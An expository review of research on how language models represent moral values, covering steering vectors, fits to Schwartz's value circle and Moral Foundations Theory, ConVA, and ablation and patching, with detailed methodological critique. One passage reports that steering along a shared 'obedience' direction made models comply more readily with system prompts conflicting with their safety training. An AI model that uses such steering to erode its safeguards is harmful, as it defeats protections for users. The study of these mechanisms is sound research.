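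Four of the methods start from the activations. Contrastive activation addition is another name for the difference of means, and sparse activation steering takes the same difference between the strengths of sparse autoencoder features. SphericalSteer rotates the activation and ODESteer moves it along a curved path, whereas the simpler methods add a fixed vector. The other three methods, OPT, BiPO and COLD-Steer, find a change that makes the model more likely to give the value-laden answer. To compare all seven, the researchers defined each method's direction as the average shift it produces in the activations. They picked the layer where the two kinds of answer separate best, without looking at the circle, so this choice should not have inflated the fit.

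Before measuring angles, the researchers subtracted the average of the 20 directions from each one. Every direction runs from neutral answers, most of them machine-written, to value-laden ones, most of them human-written, and this common component would make all 20 look alike. Removing it is sensible, but it changes what a negative cosine means. For example, suppose three directions almost coincide, with a cosine similarity of 0.9 between any two. After their average is subtracted, the similarity between any two is −0.5, an angle of 120 degrees. A negative cosine between power and caring therefore means that they are less alike than most pairs of values, though their original directions may still be similar.

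The circle makes these predictions for the centred directions:

| Steps apart | Angle | Predicted cosine | Number of pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18° | 0.95 | 20 | Caring and concern for all people |
| 3 | 54° | 0.59 | 20 | Self-direction in action and achievement |
| 5 | 90° | 0 | 20 | Self-direction in thought and power through dominance |
| 7 | 126° | −0.59 | 20 | Hedonism and tradition |
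| 10 | 180° | −1 | 10 | Power through dominance and caring |

The main measure of fit is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured cosines, which is 1 if they put the 190 pairs in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The next table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B. Its last column shows how much more often the base model chose the answer expressing a value when steered towards that value.

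| Method | Fit, base model | Fit, instruction-tuned model | Gain from steering (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse activation steering | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 |
| Raw activations, no contrast | 0.22 | 0.13 | – |
| BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 |
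| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 |

OPT steers this model about as well as most of the activation-based methods, yet its 20 vectors show almost no trace of the circle. Abootorabi and colleagues explain that optimisation can produce any direction that flips the answer, whether or not the model uses that direction to represent the value. How well a vector steers is therefore poor evidence about how the model organises values. Steering and fit to the circle are harder to separate in Llama-3.1-8B, where the three methods that fit the circle best gain 18 to 20 points and the three optimised ones gain only 6 to 7.5.

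Within a family, larger models fit the circle better. With contrastive activation addition, the correlation rises from 0.25 to 0.46 as Qwen3.5 grows from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, and from 0.13 to 0.41 as Gemma 3 grows from 1 to 12 billion. Size explains little across families, since Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters reaches only 0.38. The ranking of families is also uncertain. With the same method, Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.37 in the paper's comparison of models but 0.50 in its comparison of methods, and the higher figure would put it ahead of Qwen3.5-9B instead of behind.

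### What a correlation of one half leaves open

The square of 0.51 is 0.26, so the circle accounts for about a quarter of the variation among the 190 cosines. The rest is noise or structure that the circle does not describe. A perfect correlation would be unrealistic because people's questionnaire answers also fit the circle only approximately, as Abootorabi and colleagues point out. However, they do not compute the same correlation for human data, so it is unclear how far 0.51 falls short of the human correlation.

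A correlation of this size does not require the directions to form a circle. Suppose each direction had a cosine of 0.3 with its two neighbours and the same slightly negative cosine with all 17 others. The directions would reflect which values are neighbours, but not which are opposites or at right angles, and their rank correlation with Schwartz's circle would still be 0.53, higher than the best result in the table. Neighbours are also the easiest part of the theory to reproduce. In 8 of the 20 neighbouring pairs, both values belong to one family, such as the two kinds of power or the two kinds of security, so texts about them are bound to be similar. The researchers' scatter plot of all 190 pairs shows an upward trend with wide scatter, which hints that the pattern extends beyond neighbours. The average cosine at each of the ten distances would show directly whether it does.

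Some of the similarity may come from the labels. The Touché dataset has 9,324 arguments but supplies 25,517 items, so a typical argument appears under two or three values. If annotators often labeled the same argument both "caring" and "concern for all people", the two directions would be computed partly from the same sentences. Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis on a sample in which about half the items had a single label. On Qwen3.5-9B, the figure for the best method fell from 0.51 to 0.31, and the figure for contrastive activation addition fell from 0.46 to 0.32. They attribute the drop to the changed mix of texts, because the figure for raw activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12. But raw activations come from the same value-laden answers, so shared sentences would have inflated that figure too. Paraphrasing every item left contrastive activation addition at 0.46, so exact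 wording is an unlikely explanation.

The paper reports a p-value below 10⁻¹³ for its best correlation. According to the appendix, this comes from a standard test over 190 observations, which treats the 190 cosines as independent. But the cosines come from only 20 vectors, and each vector enters 19 of them, so if the 200 texts about hedonism are unusual, 19 cosines shift together. A permutation test would account for this by shuffling the names of the 20 values many times and counting how often a random order fits as well as Schwartz's. The correlation of 0.51 would probably remain significant, since the same method gives 0.45 on a fresh sample of texts and 0.42 on Llama-3.1-8B. The p-value of 0.002 for raw activations is much less reliable.

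### Whether steering one value moves its neighbours

If the circle describes how a model uses values, steering towards achievement should make answers that favour power more likely and answers that favour caring less likely. Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards each value in turn and measured the change in the model's choices on items about each of the other 19, which gives 380 changes. Steering towards some values has a strong effect on all the others, and some values are easy to raise whichever value is steered towards. The researchers subtracted both effects to leave the part specific to each pair, then averaged these remainders at each of the ten distances between values on the circle.

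In Llama-3.1-8B, average transfer for the best activation-based method falls almost steadily from neighbours to opposites, with a rank correlation of 0.99 between closeness and transfer. The lowest of the four activation-based methods scores 0.43, and the three optimised methods score below zero. In Qwen3.5-9B, the activation-based methods score 0.33 to 0.83 and the optimised methods 0.08 to 0.20. The steady decline is better evidence for the circle than the angles are, because resemblance between neighbours alone could not produce it over all ten distances.

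The paper's abstract goes further and reports that steering suppresses opposing values. But subtracting the general effects forces some of the remainders below zero, so a negative remainder for caring can mean that caring rose, but by less than other values did. The shared arguments are a problem here too, since the test items for neighbouring values may cover the same topics. The fit to the circle has a correlation of 0.84 with transfer, and the gain on the target value has one of 0.78, but these are too close to tell apart with only 14 combinations of method and model.

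Yu and colleagues tested a relation between the two theories by steering 14 models along a direction from authority to care, then giving them a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory. Moral psychology predicts that scores for universalism and benevolence should rise, and that scores for tradition and conformity should fall. The scores changed in the predicted direction in 43 of 56 cases, but the errors cluster. In the base version of Mistral-7B, all four scores changed in the wrong direction. Answers to a single question about political views moved in the predicted liberal direction in only 4 of the 14 models.

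### Six foundations at similar angles

Moral Foundations Theory predicts less about how its directions should relate. Reblitz-Richardson distinguishes three patterns they could form: a single general moral direction (cosines near 1), directions as unrelated as arbitrary concepts (cosines near 0), or distinct directions that share a component. In OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine among the six foundation directions is 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees, which fits the third pattern. The same procedure gives 0.013 for six non-moral properties of text, such as tense and sentiment. The shared component appears early in training. The average cosine is 0.06 before training, peaks at 0.34 after 5,000 steps, and then declines slowly to 0.29.

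The gap between 0.26 and 0.013 is large, but the non-moral properties, such as tense and sentiment, are unrelated. Six sports or six kinds of weather would be a fairer comparison, because they would show how similar directions usually are within a single subject. Emotional charge could also explain the shared component, and Reblitz-Richardson has not yet ruled it out.

Another of his controls shows how much the cosine between two directions depends on the contrasting texts. The main procedure contrasts each concept with its own matched sentences. In this control, he contrasted six non-moral concepts with one shared pool of neutral sentences, and the average cosine between their directions was 0.53, twice the figure for the moral concepts. The shared pool added the same component to all six directions. Angles from studies that use different contrasts are therefore not comparable.

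The six directions span five dimensions at every layer, which is the maximum possible. The calculation first subtracts the average direction, so the six remainders add up to zero and any five of them determine the sixth. Six random directions also span five dimensions, and so do the probe directions from the network before training. The result rules out a collapse into one or two dimensions, as Reblitz-Richardson says, but it gives no reason to think that morality has five dimensions in a language model.

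The theory's division into individualizing and binding foundations does not appear. At the layer the paper displays, the average cosine is 0.265 within the two groups and 0.260 between them. The formal test could not have confirmed the division, because six foundations can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so the p-value would be 0.10 even if the predicted grouping fitted best. In the 1B model, the predicted grouping never ranks higher than fourth. Care and sanctity cluster together most often, at 10 of 16 layers, perhaps because both concern protecting something vulnerable. But at the displayed layer, all 15 cosines lie between 0.19 and 0.33, and care is closer to fairness than to sanctity. When directions are so nearly equidistant, small errors can change which two cluster.

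Abootorabi and colleagues did find a slight separation between two groups, though they divide the foundations differently, putting care and equality in one group and proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity in the other. With contrastive activation addition, cosine similarities within groups exceed those between groups by about 0.10 in both models they tested, compared with less than 0.002 for raw activations. They report no p-value, and because there are only 15 ways to pick two foundations out of six, a permutation test could not give a p-value below 0.05 here either.

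Yu and colleagues measure how well Reddit posts about one foundation separate from posts about another, and the groups they find don't match the theory's. Loyalty and authority nearly merge in all 14 models. Fairness is closer to authority than to care in 12 of them, and sanctity is separate from all the other foundations in 12. Care is also mostly separate, so fairness, loyalty and authority form a cluster. In the OLMo cosines, loyalty and authority are again the closest pair at the displayed layer, but sanctity is not separate from the rest. Part of the merging may be an artefact, because loyalty was the hardest foundation to detect in the Reddit posts, and a direction that barely detects loyalty cannot separate it from other foundations.

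### What instruction tuning changes

In Abootorabi and colleagues' comparison of seven methods on Qwen3.5-9B, the results of all seven fit the circle less well after instruction tuning, which they describe as a drift in value geometry. That result covers one model. Yu and colleagues compared seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models and found that the effect of tuning depends on the developer. In Qwen2.5-7B, tuning reduced the standardised distance between each of the five foundations and ordinary breaches of convention by 0.09 to 0.34. It increased the distance for care by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B and for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral-7B. The 70-billion-parameter Llama hardly changed.

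Their comparison is biased towards finding losses. For each foundation, they chose the layer where the base model separates posts best and tested the tuned model at that same layer. Some of the base model's advantage there will be due to chance and can't be expected to carry over to the tuned model. The increases in Llama and Mistral are therefore more convincing than the decreases in Qwen. One simple explanation consistent with both studies is that tuning rearranges value directions according to the developer's training recipe, and Qwen's recipe happens to make them less distinct.

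### The circle in questionnaire answers

Schwartz found his circle of values in correlations across people, so the closest counterpart in a language model is a set of correlations across personas. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, a 57-item values questionnaire 300 times under each of five prompts. They mapped the correlations between the 19 values across sessions in two dimensions, then measured the squared distance between this map and one based on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups.

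The models did badly on the plain questionnaire. The distance was between 0.42 and 0.92, where 0 is a perfect match, and GPT-4 ranked caring 18th of the 19 values, though people rank it first. Giving the model a name, a demographic profile or an invented biography usually helped. By far the most consistent results came from instructing the model to answer as a person who holds one particular value, such as obeying all rules and laws. This "value anchor" reduced the distance to between 0.10 and 0.23. The named value received the highest ratings, and in five of the six models the ratings of the other values fell smoothly the farther they were from it around the circle.

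Rozen and colleagues interpret this as an implicit understanding of how human values are structured, which seems right as a claim about what the models know. The models could work out what else a rule-abiding person would care about, although the theory and its questionnaires are widely published and the training data may have included descriptions of the circle itself. Under the value anchor, the variation between sessions came from the researchers, who assigned a different value each time. Some models came about as close to the human map without a named value. GPT-4 scored 0.22 and 0.25 with invented biographies, and Gemma 2 9B scored 0.12 in one of its two runs with names alone. But these prompts also assign a character, and the plain questionnaire, which assigns none, gave poor results with every model. The results show that a model can portray people whose values fit together, but this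 does not mean that its default persona has such values.

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion with a different method. They asked Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B questions about 17 values while having the models play 100 different roles, and while amplifying single sparse autoencoder features. A causal discovery algorithm then used the answers to infer a graph of which values influence which. They compared this graph with one that GPT-4o drew from Schwartz's theory. They checked, in new roles and on new questions, whether a change in one value came with changes in the values that each graph places downstream of it.

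| Model and intervention | Model's own graph: values expected to change | Model's own graph: values expected to stay | GPT-4o's graph: values expected to change | GPT-4o's graph: values expected to stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, roles | 69% | 56% | 51% | 60% |
| Gemma-2B, features | 57% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| Llama3-8B, roles | 57% | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| Llama3-8B, features | 74% | 46% | 49% | 55% |

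The percentages are how often the values in each group changed. In every row, the values that GPT-4o's graph predicted would stay the same changed more often than the ones it predicted would change. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models' value structures differ from human ones, but their comparison included no human answers. Schwartz's theory describes which values go together but gives no causal order that GPT-4o could have copied, and several of the 17 values, such as social cynicism and breadth of interest, are not on his list. Testing whether the models differ from people would require running the same algorithm on people's answers to the same questions.

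### Whether separable directions favour moral pluralism

Yu and colleagues conclude that their separate directions support moral pluralism over the theory of dyadic morality. Moral pluralism holds that morality rests on several distinct concerns, while dyadic morality, proposed by Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray, traces all moral judgement to perceived harm.

The harm theory does not predict a single direction, so finding several does not count against it. People could condemn betrayal, disobedience and desecration because they perceive a victim in each, and still describe them in different words. A language model has to tell these kinds of act apart to predict the next word, whichever theory is true. Theft, arson and fraud would surely have separable directions too, but that would not be evidence against the view that all three are crimes because they hurt people.

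The choice of texts also favours separation. The model that generated the vignettes was instructed to keep other concerns out, so a vignette about emotional harm could not involve authority or group membership. The researchers kept only those posts from the Reddit corpus that had a single moral label, which removes the cases where concerns mix. If separability under these conditions still supported pluralism, the near-merger of loyalty and authority in all 14 models would count against treating those two as distinct foundations. Yu and colleagues caution in an appendix that the clusters reflect training pressures and do not test Moral Foundations Theory as an account of human cognition, and the same caution applies to their main inference.

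The angles between the directions offer slightly better evidence. If harm were the common ingredient of all moral concerns, we might expect the care direction, which comes from texts about harm, to resemble the other five more than they resemble each other. In the OLMo cosines that Reblitz-Richardson displays, it resembles them least. Its average cosine with the other directions is 0.23, compared with 0.24 to 0.29 for the rest. This counts a little against the harm theory, but the differences are small, and the theory's defenders use a broader definition of harm than the one in the care foundation.

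An experiment that bears on the dispute would have to include moral judgments. People would rate acts, including supposedly harmless offences such as defiling a flag in private, for both wrongness and perceived harm. Researchers would then test whether the foundation directions help predict the wrongness ratings among acts that people consider equally harmful. If they do, those ratings depend on more than perceived harm.

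## Whether models act on these directions

A direction can be easy to read from a model's activations, and form the angle with neighbouring directions that a theory predicts, without influencing what the model does. In the toy model with three numbers per activation, suppose the next layer uses only the second number to determine whether the reply is kind or unkind. The probe (1, 0, 0) still separates the caring texts from the errands, but adding a hundred to the first number would not change the reply.

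Researchers test whether a model uses a direction by changing its activations and observing the output. Steering adds a vector to the activations and shows what that vector can cause. Ablation removes a direction or disables a component of the network, and activation patching copies part of the activations from one text into the model's processing of another. Ablation and patching come closer to showing what the model relies on when it runs normally.

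### Framing that a base model ignores

Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, in *Decoded but Unused* (2026), describe information that one model uses and a closely related model does not. They wrote sympathetic, condemning and abstract versions of 100 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. They gave these to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B and measured how much higher each model scored "Yes" than "No" as its next word. The scores are logits, the raw values that a model converts into probabilities.

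| Measurement | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe for sympathetic or condemning framing | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Average shift towards "Yes" under sympathetic framing, in logits | 0.04 | 12.18 |
| Dilemmas that shift towards "Yes" | 51% | 83% |
| Cosine between framing direction and verdict direction at layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

The framing direction is a difference of means, and the verdict direction is the difference between the output weights for "Yes" and "No". In the base model the two directions are almost perpendicular, so framing has almost no effect on the verdict, but in the tuned model they are about 72 degrees apart.

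Interventions on the tuned model's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, support this interpretation. When Konrad and colleagues replaced the output of ten selected heads with its average over all the dilemmas, the shift fell from 12.18 to 5.04. Doing the same to ten random heads gave a shift of 12.41. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning changes how the model reads out an existing representation.

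The evidence about the base model is weaker. A model that has only learned to continue text may not treat "Yes" and "No" as verdicts, and if so, no feature of the dilemma could shift its answer. Base models do give moral verdicts when the prompt is a sentence to complete. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) gave 14 models phrases such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally", along with a version in which someone mocks the child, and compared the probabilities of approving and disapproving words. It measured how much each attention head contributes to the difference by patching one head at a time. The contributions were distributed similarly in each base model and its tuned version, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. In the four smallest model pairs, the heads had larger effects before tuning. Base models can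 therefore act on moral content, and the null result for Gemma may be specific to framing or to yes-or-no questions.

### Questionnaire answers and dose

Yu and colleagues measured how a model's answers about moral foundations change with the strength of steering. They had models rate questionnaire items from 1 to 5 while adding a foundation's vector to the activation at the last token of the prompt. The score is the average rating, weighted by the probability the model gives each option. If the five options have probabilities of 5%, 10%, 25%, 40% and 20%, the score is 3.6. The steering strength, ρ, is the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical length of an activation at that layer. They tried seven strengths from −0.20 to 0.20 and fitted a straight line to the scores.

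In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score rose with the dose and a straight line accounted for at least 90% of the variation. The exceptions were care and authority in the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B.

This result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many random vectors might pass the same test. Almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range, so a random vector might also give a linear response. Its slope would be positive at some layers and negative at others, and a vector needs only one qualifying layer to pass. Yu and colleagues don't report any tests of steering with random vectors, so it is unclear how many of the 68 successes depend on what the vector represents.

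The size of the slopes is more informative. Tuning raises the slope from 0.41 to 1.42 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral-7B. At the strongest dose, these slopes correspond to shifts of 0.28 points on the five-point scale for the tuned Llama and 0.52 for the tuned Mistral, but less than 0.1 for either base model. In the four Qwen pairs, by contrast, the base model responds two to four times as strongly as the tuned one. This pattern agrees with how tuning changed the distinctness of the foundations in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

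In four models, Yu and colleagues also steered with sparse autoencoder features, using the sum of the ten features closest to each foundation's direction. The slope was steeper than with the full vector in 17 of 20 combinations. In the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, however, the strongest dose of these features lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the full vector. Part of the stronger response may therefore come from disturbing the model more overall. The features are also broader than their labels. For example, one that the researchers list under authority responds to mentions of assistants and their job titles.

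All these scores come from a questionnaire, and each vector's main test covers only the items about its own foundation. A "care" vector that made the model agree more with every statement would therefore pass. The experiment with Schwartz's questionnaire partly addresses this problem, because most of the predicted shifts appeared even after the researchers subtracted each model's average rating. But that experiment used a vector from authority to care, so it doesn't rule out the problem for the five separate foundation vectors. It also doesn't show whether a model that rates loyalty more highly would make more loyal choices when given a task.

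### ConVA

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, came closer to testing choices by steering models' open-ended answers to dilemmas. Their method, ConVA, covers Schwartz's ten values one at a time.

The paper begins with the problem that medical vocabulary caused in the toy example. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for sentences for and against security, words such as "digital" and "financial" were frequent only in the sentences in favour. Of the 25 most frequent words on each side, 22 did not appear in the other side's list. A vector computed from these sentences would partly represent finance and computers. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o write 100 varied sentences expressing a value, then rewrite each one so that the person acts against the value in the same situation, keeping the wording otherwise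 as similar as possible. This reduced the unshared words to 8, and those left on the positive side were words like "safe" and "secure".

A linear probe trained on these pairs, with weights w and a constant b, turns an activation e into a probability that the value is present. ConVA then computes ε, the smallest shift along the probe's direction that raises this probability to a chosen level P₀. If the probability is already at least P₀, ε is 0. Otherwise, ε = (ln(P₀/(1 − P₀)) − w · e − b)/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w.

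In the toy model, let w = (2, 1, 2), which has length 3, and let b = −10 and P₀ = 0.9:

| Text | w · e + b | Probability of caring | Push ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting up with a sick neighbour | 5 | 0.993 | 0 |
| Driving a friend to the clinic | 3 | 0.953 | 0 |
| Renewing a library card | −4 | 0.018 | 2.07 |
| Waiting for a bus | −6 | 0.002 | 2.73 |

Ordinary steering would push all four texts by the same amount, including the two that need no push. ConVA applies its calculation to every token at each layer where the probe is accurate, except the last five, where steering tended to make the text less fluent.

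ConVA uses a gate, a separate classifier that detects human values in text, to determine whether to steer. If the classifier finds that a prompt is unrelated to the target value, the model runs unchanged. On four MMLU subjects, including astronomy and jurisprudence, Llama-2-7b-chat scored 0.476 without steering, 0.455 with ConVA, and 0.272 with ConVA but no gate. Guessing among four options would give 0.25, so steering without the gate nearly eliminates the model's ability to answer these questions. The gate preserves that ability by keeping steering off. For prompts that involve the value, steering is on, and the study measures fluency and agreement with the value, which would not show whether the model still reasons well.

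Three people rated 100 of Llama-2-7b-chat's steered answers, ten for each value. The ranges show the lowest and highest of the three raters' figures.

| Method | Answers that favour the value | Fluent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt telling the model that it holds the value | 30–43% | 99–100% |
| Difference of means | 47–52% | 85–86% |
| ConVA | 79–87% | 99–100% |

GPT-4o agreed with the raters' majority on 94% of the judgments about values. With GPT-4o as the judge, ConVA also did better than the alternatives on most values in newer Llama and Qwen models. Power was among the hardest values to steer. ConVA succeeded about as often when the prompt told the model to play someone who violates the value as it did without such a prompt.

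The measure favours one-sided answers. A typical question for achievement asks whether to put performance at work ahead of one's health, and an answer counts as a success if it puts performance first. Llama-2-7b-chat often lists pros and cons instead, which counts as a failure, and this may be why prompting did so badly. In all ten sample questions the paper prints for achievement, the option that fits the value comes first, so a vector that simply made the model say yes would score well. The vectors do have some content related to their values. When Jin and colleagues converted them into the words they make most likely, the vector for achievement gave "perseverance" and the one for hedonism "indulge". But Jin and colleagues did not swap the options in the questions, or steer towards hedonism on questions about achievement, so it is hard to tell whether the vectors promote a particular value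 or just agreement.

### Values a model is told to express

A model can express a value with or without a prompt telling it to. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, asked whether the same vectors are involved in both cases. They collected 26,334 real user queries relevant to Schwartz's values and had models answer them once with no system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) and once with a system prompt that assigned a value. They used GPT-4o-mini to sort the answers by whether they expressed the value, then used a difference of means to compute one unprompted and one prompted vector per value.

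The two vectors for a value have positive cosine similarity at every layer. To separate them, the researchers removed each vector's projection onto the other and also steered with the remainders. The scores for the target value in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over ten values and five languages, changed as follows.

| Vector added | Questionnaire (six-point scale) | Free-form answers (scored from 0 to 10) |
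|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Remainder of the unprompted vector | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Remainder of the prompted vector | +1.62 | +0.52 |

On the questionnaire, the prompted vector keeps almost three quarters of its effect after removing everything it shares with the direction the model uses when it expresses the value unasked. Han and colleagues found that what the prompted vectors add is largely the same for all ten values. The differences between prompted and unprompted vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.476 with one another. Steering models along the average of these differences made them follow instructions better in general. For example, they marked gender in translations as the prompt required, and they complied more readily with system prompts that conflict with their safety training. This shared component appears to represent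 obedience to the prompt more than any particular value.

Prompted and unprompted vectors also affect style differently. Steering with the prompted remainder for achievement made the model repeat words such as "achieve", "excellence" and "goal", while steering with the unprompted vector led it to use ordinary words such as "work" and "project". Only the parts that the prompted and unprompted vectors share form a rough version of Schwartz's circle.

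The table's last column deserves more attention than the study gives it. The prompted remainder loses its advantage when models answer in their own words, and the two remainders work about equally well. Questionnaires seem especially sensitive to whatever makes a model go along with a prompt. Yu and colleagues derived their vectors from vignettes, without prompts that assign values, so their vectors may not contain this component. Still, the comparison shows that a large shift in questionnaire answers can correspond to only a small shift in free text.

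A value expressed unprompted is not necessarily the model's own. Han and colleagues derived their achievement vector by contrasting answers that express achievement with answers that do not. These answers respond to different queries, whereas ConVA holds the situation fixed, so the vector may partly represent the subject of careers.

### When steering fails

Average effects hide much of the unreliability of steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that effects vary widely between individual prompts and that many target behaviours cannot be steered reliably at all. It also identifies two properties of the training data that predict reliability, one of which is agreement among the training pairs. Each pair of contrasting texts gives one difference between activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. For example, the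 differences (3, 1), (3, 0) and (3, −1) average to (3, 0), and so do (3, 4), (3, 0) and (3, −4). The first and last differences have a cosine similarity of 0.8 in the first set and −0.28 in the second. Both sets give the same steering vector, but it describes the first set well and the second badly. Steering is more reliable for behaviours whose training pairs resemble the first set.

The other predictor is how cleanly the two kinds of text separate along the vector. A probe can be accurate even when steering along the vector has little effect, because the probe may find a direction that the average difference misses or that the model does not use. In *Shingeki no Features*, a study of 40 *Attack on Titan* dilemmas with Gemma 3 4B, probes identified the framing with up to 80% accuracy after controls for writing style, but steering along the average framing direction recovered less than 5%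 of the difference in verdicts. *Decoded but Unused* suggests that one vector may be too few to capture the framing effect. Removing a four-dimensional subspace from the tuned model's activations at layer 25 eliminated 99% of the effect, while removing random subspaces of the same size eliminated at most 5%.

The amount of training data matters for some values but not others. In Qwen2.5-14B, Jin and colleagues could discard a fifth of the training pairs without loss for hedonism and stimulation, but the same cut lowered the success rates for achievement and power by about 13% to 40%. A weak response on a vector's own questionnaire is another warning sign. The base version of Mistral-7B, whose scores on Schwartz's questionnaire moved the wrong way, also has one of the flattest slopes in Yu and colleagues' study.

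Strong steering causes a different kind of failure, a loss of general ability. In the 11 models that Yu and colleagues checked, strengths up to 0.20 lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by at most 2.25 points, but twice that strength lowered them by up to 5.2 points. *In-Distribution Steering* tries to avoid this damage by adjusting the strength to each input.

### What a working vector identifies

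If steering with a vector for benevolence reliably makes a model's choices more benevolent, many other vectors would have the same effect, so the result doesn't establish that this vector is the model's representation of benevolence.

Let S be the score that the researcher measures, and let g be its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activation raises S fastest. Adding a small positive multiple ε of a unit vector u changes S by about ε(g · u), so S rises whenever u is less than 90 degrees from g, which is true of half of all directions. In the toy model, suppose S depends only on the first number, so that g = (1, 0, 0). The vectors (2/3, 1/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, −2/3) have a cosine similarity of −0.11, and neither points along g. Both still raise S by 2/3 per unit, so the experiment can't distinguish them.

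Real models show the same ambiguity. Abootorabi and colleagues' optimised vectors steered models without reproducing Schwartz's circle, and Han and colleagues raised value scores with a vector for obedience. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reports a similar result for six moral systems in 13 models. Each system has its own direction, and a probe can distinguish them, but one system's direction can replace another's when researchers intervene. The directions appear to act through a shared subspace that represents endorsement.

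Liga and colleagues tested whether the components behind moral verdicts are specific to morality. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a moral respect, and others that differ in prudence (such as inspecting or forgetting the tent before a first camping trip), manners, taste or the use of evidence. Five annotators who did not know the intended categories checked the pairs. In each of the 14 models, the researchers took the ten attention heads they had previously identified as moral. These heads accounted for the same share of the effect in moral pairs as in the other normative pairs, with a ratio of 1.00 (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Adding a single direction also shifted moral judgments, other normative judgments and descriptions of things alike.

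In Llama-3.2-1B, 91 sparse features that separated moral from neutral prompts depended heavily on the word "morally". Their average activation on prompts ending in that word was 0.150, and it fell to 0.007 when the researchers replaced the word with "typically". Adding "morally" to neutral prompts raised the average from 0.001 to 0.096. Yu and colleagues did not run this check, but they chose their features by a different method, so this result does not show that theirs have the same flaw.

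The models can usually identify which kind of norm is at stake. When Liga and colleagues asked what a phrase was a matter of, every model chose the annotators' category for 81% to 92% of the prompts. To test whether the models' verdicts depend on this information, the researchers removed the direction for the moral category from one layer of eight models, or replaced it with another category's direction. In seven of the eight, the preference for the better version of a moral pair fell by 2% to 11%, while the preference in other pairs fell less or not at all. These seven models therefore use the information, but most of their preference in moral pairs remains without that direction.

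## A single direction for good or for preferred

Models that keep most of their moral preferences without a specifically moral direction may rely on a broader evaluation that covers morals, manners and taste. The strongest claim about value directions is that this overall evaluation lies along one line, so that a single projection measures how good a model takes something to be, or how much it prefers it. These two can differ, since people sometimes prefer what they think is bad. The evidence for a direction that tracks preference is much better than for one that tracks goodness.

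### Early results on morality and wellbeing

Schramowski and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) to identify a "moral dimension" in BERT, a language model older than today's chatbots. PCA finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, without using labels. In the toy model, the four texts about caring and errands vary most along (0.71, 0, 0.71), which accounts for 59% of their variance. Their projections onto this direction, the first principal component, are 4.95, 3.54, 2.12 and 0.71, so it separates caring from errands. This works because the researcher picked texts that differ mainly in that respect. If the texts were in two languages, the first component would probably separate the languages instead.

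Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, applied PCA to pairs of scenarios from ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgments. In one pair, someone buys a new toothbrush whose bristles either feel soft or hurt their gums, and the task is to pick the more pleasant scenario. They got the best result by running PCA on the differences between paired activations, which removes much of what the two scenarios share, such as the toothbrush. The first component of an OpenAI embedding model then picked the right scenario in 73.7% of test pairs, the highest score among many combinations of model and prompt. BERT-large scored 74.6% after training on the labelled examples, whereas the PCA method needed labels only to learn which end of the component was the pleasant one.

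The main objection is that the dataset's picture of welfare is very simple. Its labels reflect how pleasant a typical person from the US would find short everyday scenarios. A direction that ranks such scenarios may be useless for weighing a painful truth against a comfortable lie. Even on this narrow task, accuracy kept rising until 10 to 50 components were used. An embedding model also makes no choices, so the result concerns how a model represents what people find pleasant and leaves open whether any model prefers it.

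### Good, true and agreed with

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, applied PCA to a model that does give verdicts. They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to support or oppose 175 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." At layer 28, the first component accounts for 26.3% of the variance, and projections onto it correlate at 0.89 with the model's decisions, far above any other component.

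Steering along this component also changed how positive the model judged news headlines to be. It shifted the model's choices between words like "correct" and "incorrect" but not between "apple" and "banana". The component also tracks the model's judgments of alphabetical facts, such as whether a comes before b. Lu and colleagues conclude that one axis, which they call the Valence-Assent Axis, represents both what is good and what is true.

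They report that projections of the alphabetical statements onto this axis correlate at 0.995 with projections onto a separately derived truth direction. This does not mean the two directions coincide, because any two directions that separate true statements from false ones will give strongly correlated projections over a set containing both. In the toy model, v and (1, 0, 0) are 48 degrees apart, yet the projections of the four texts onto them correlate at 0.89.

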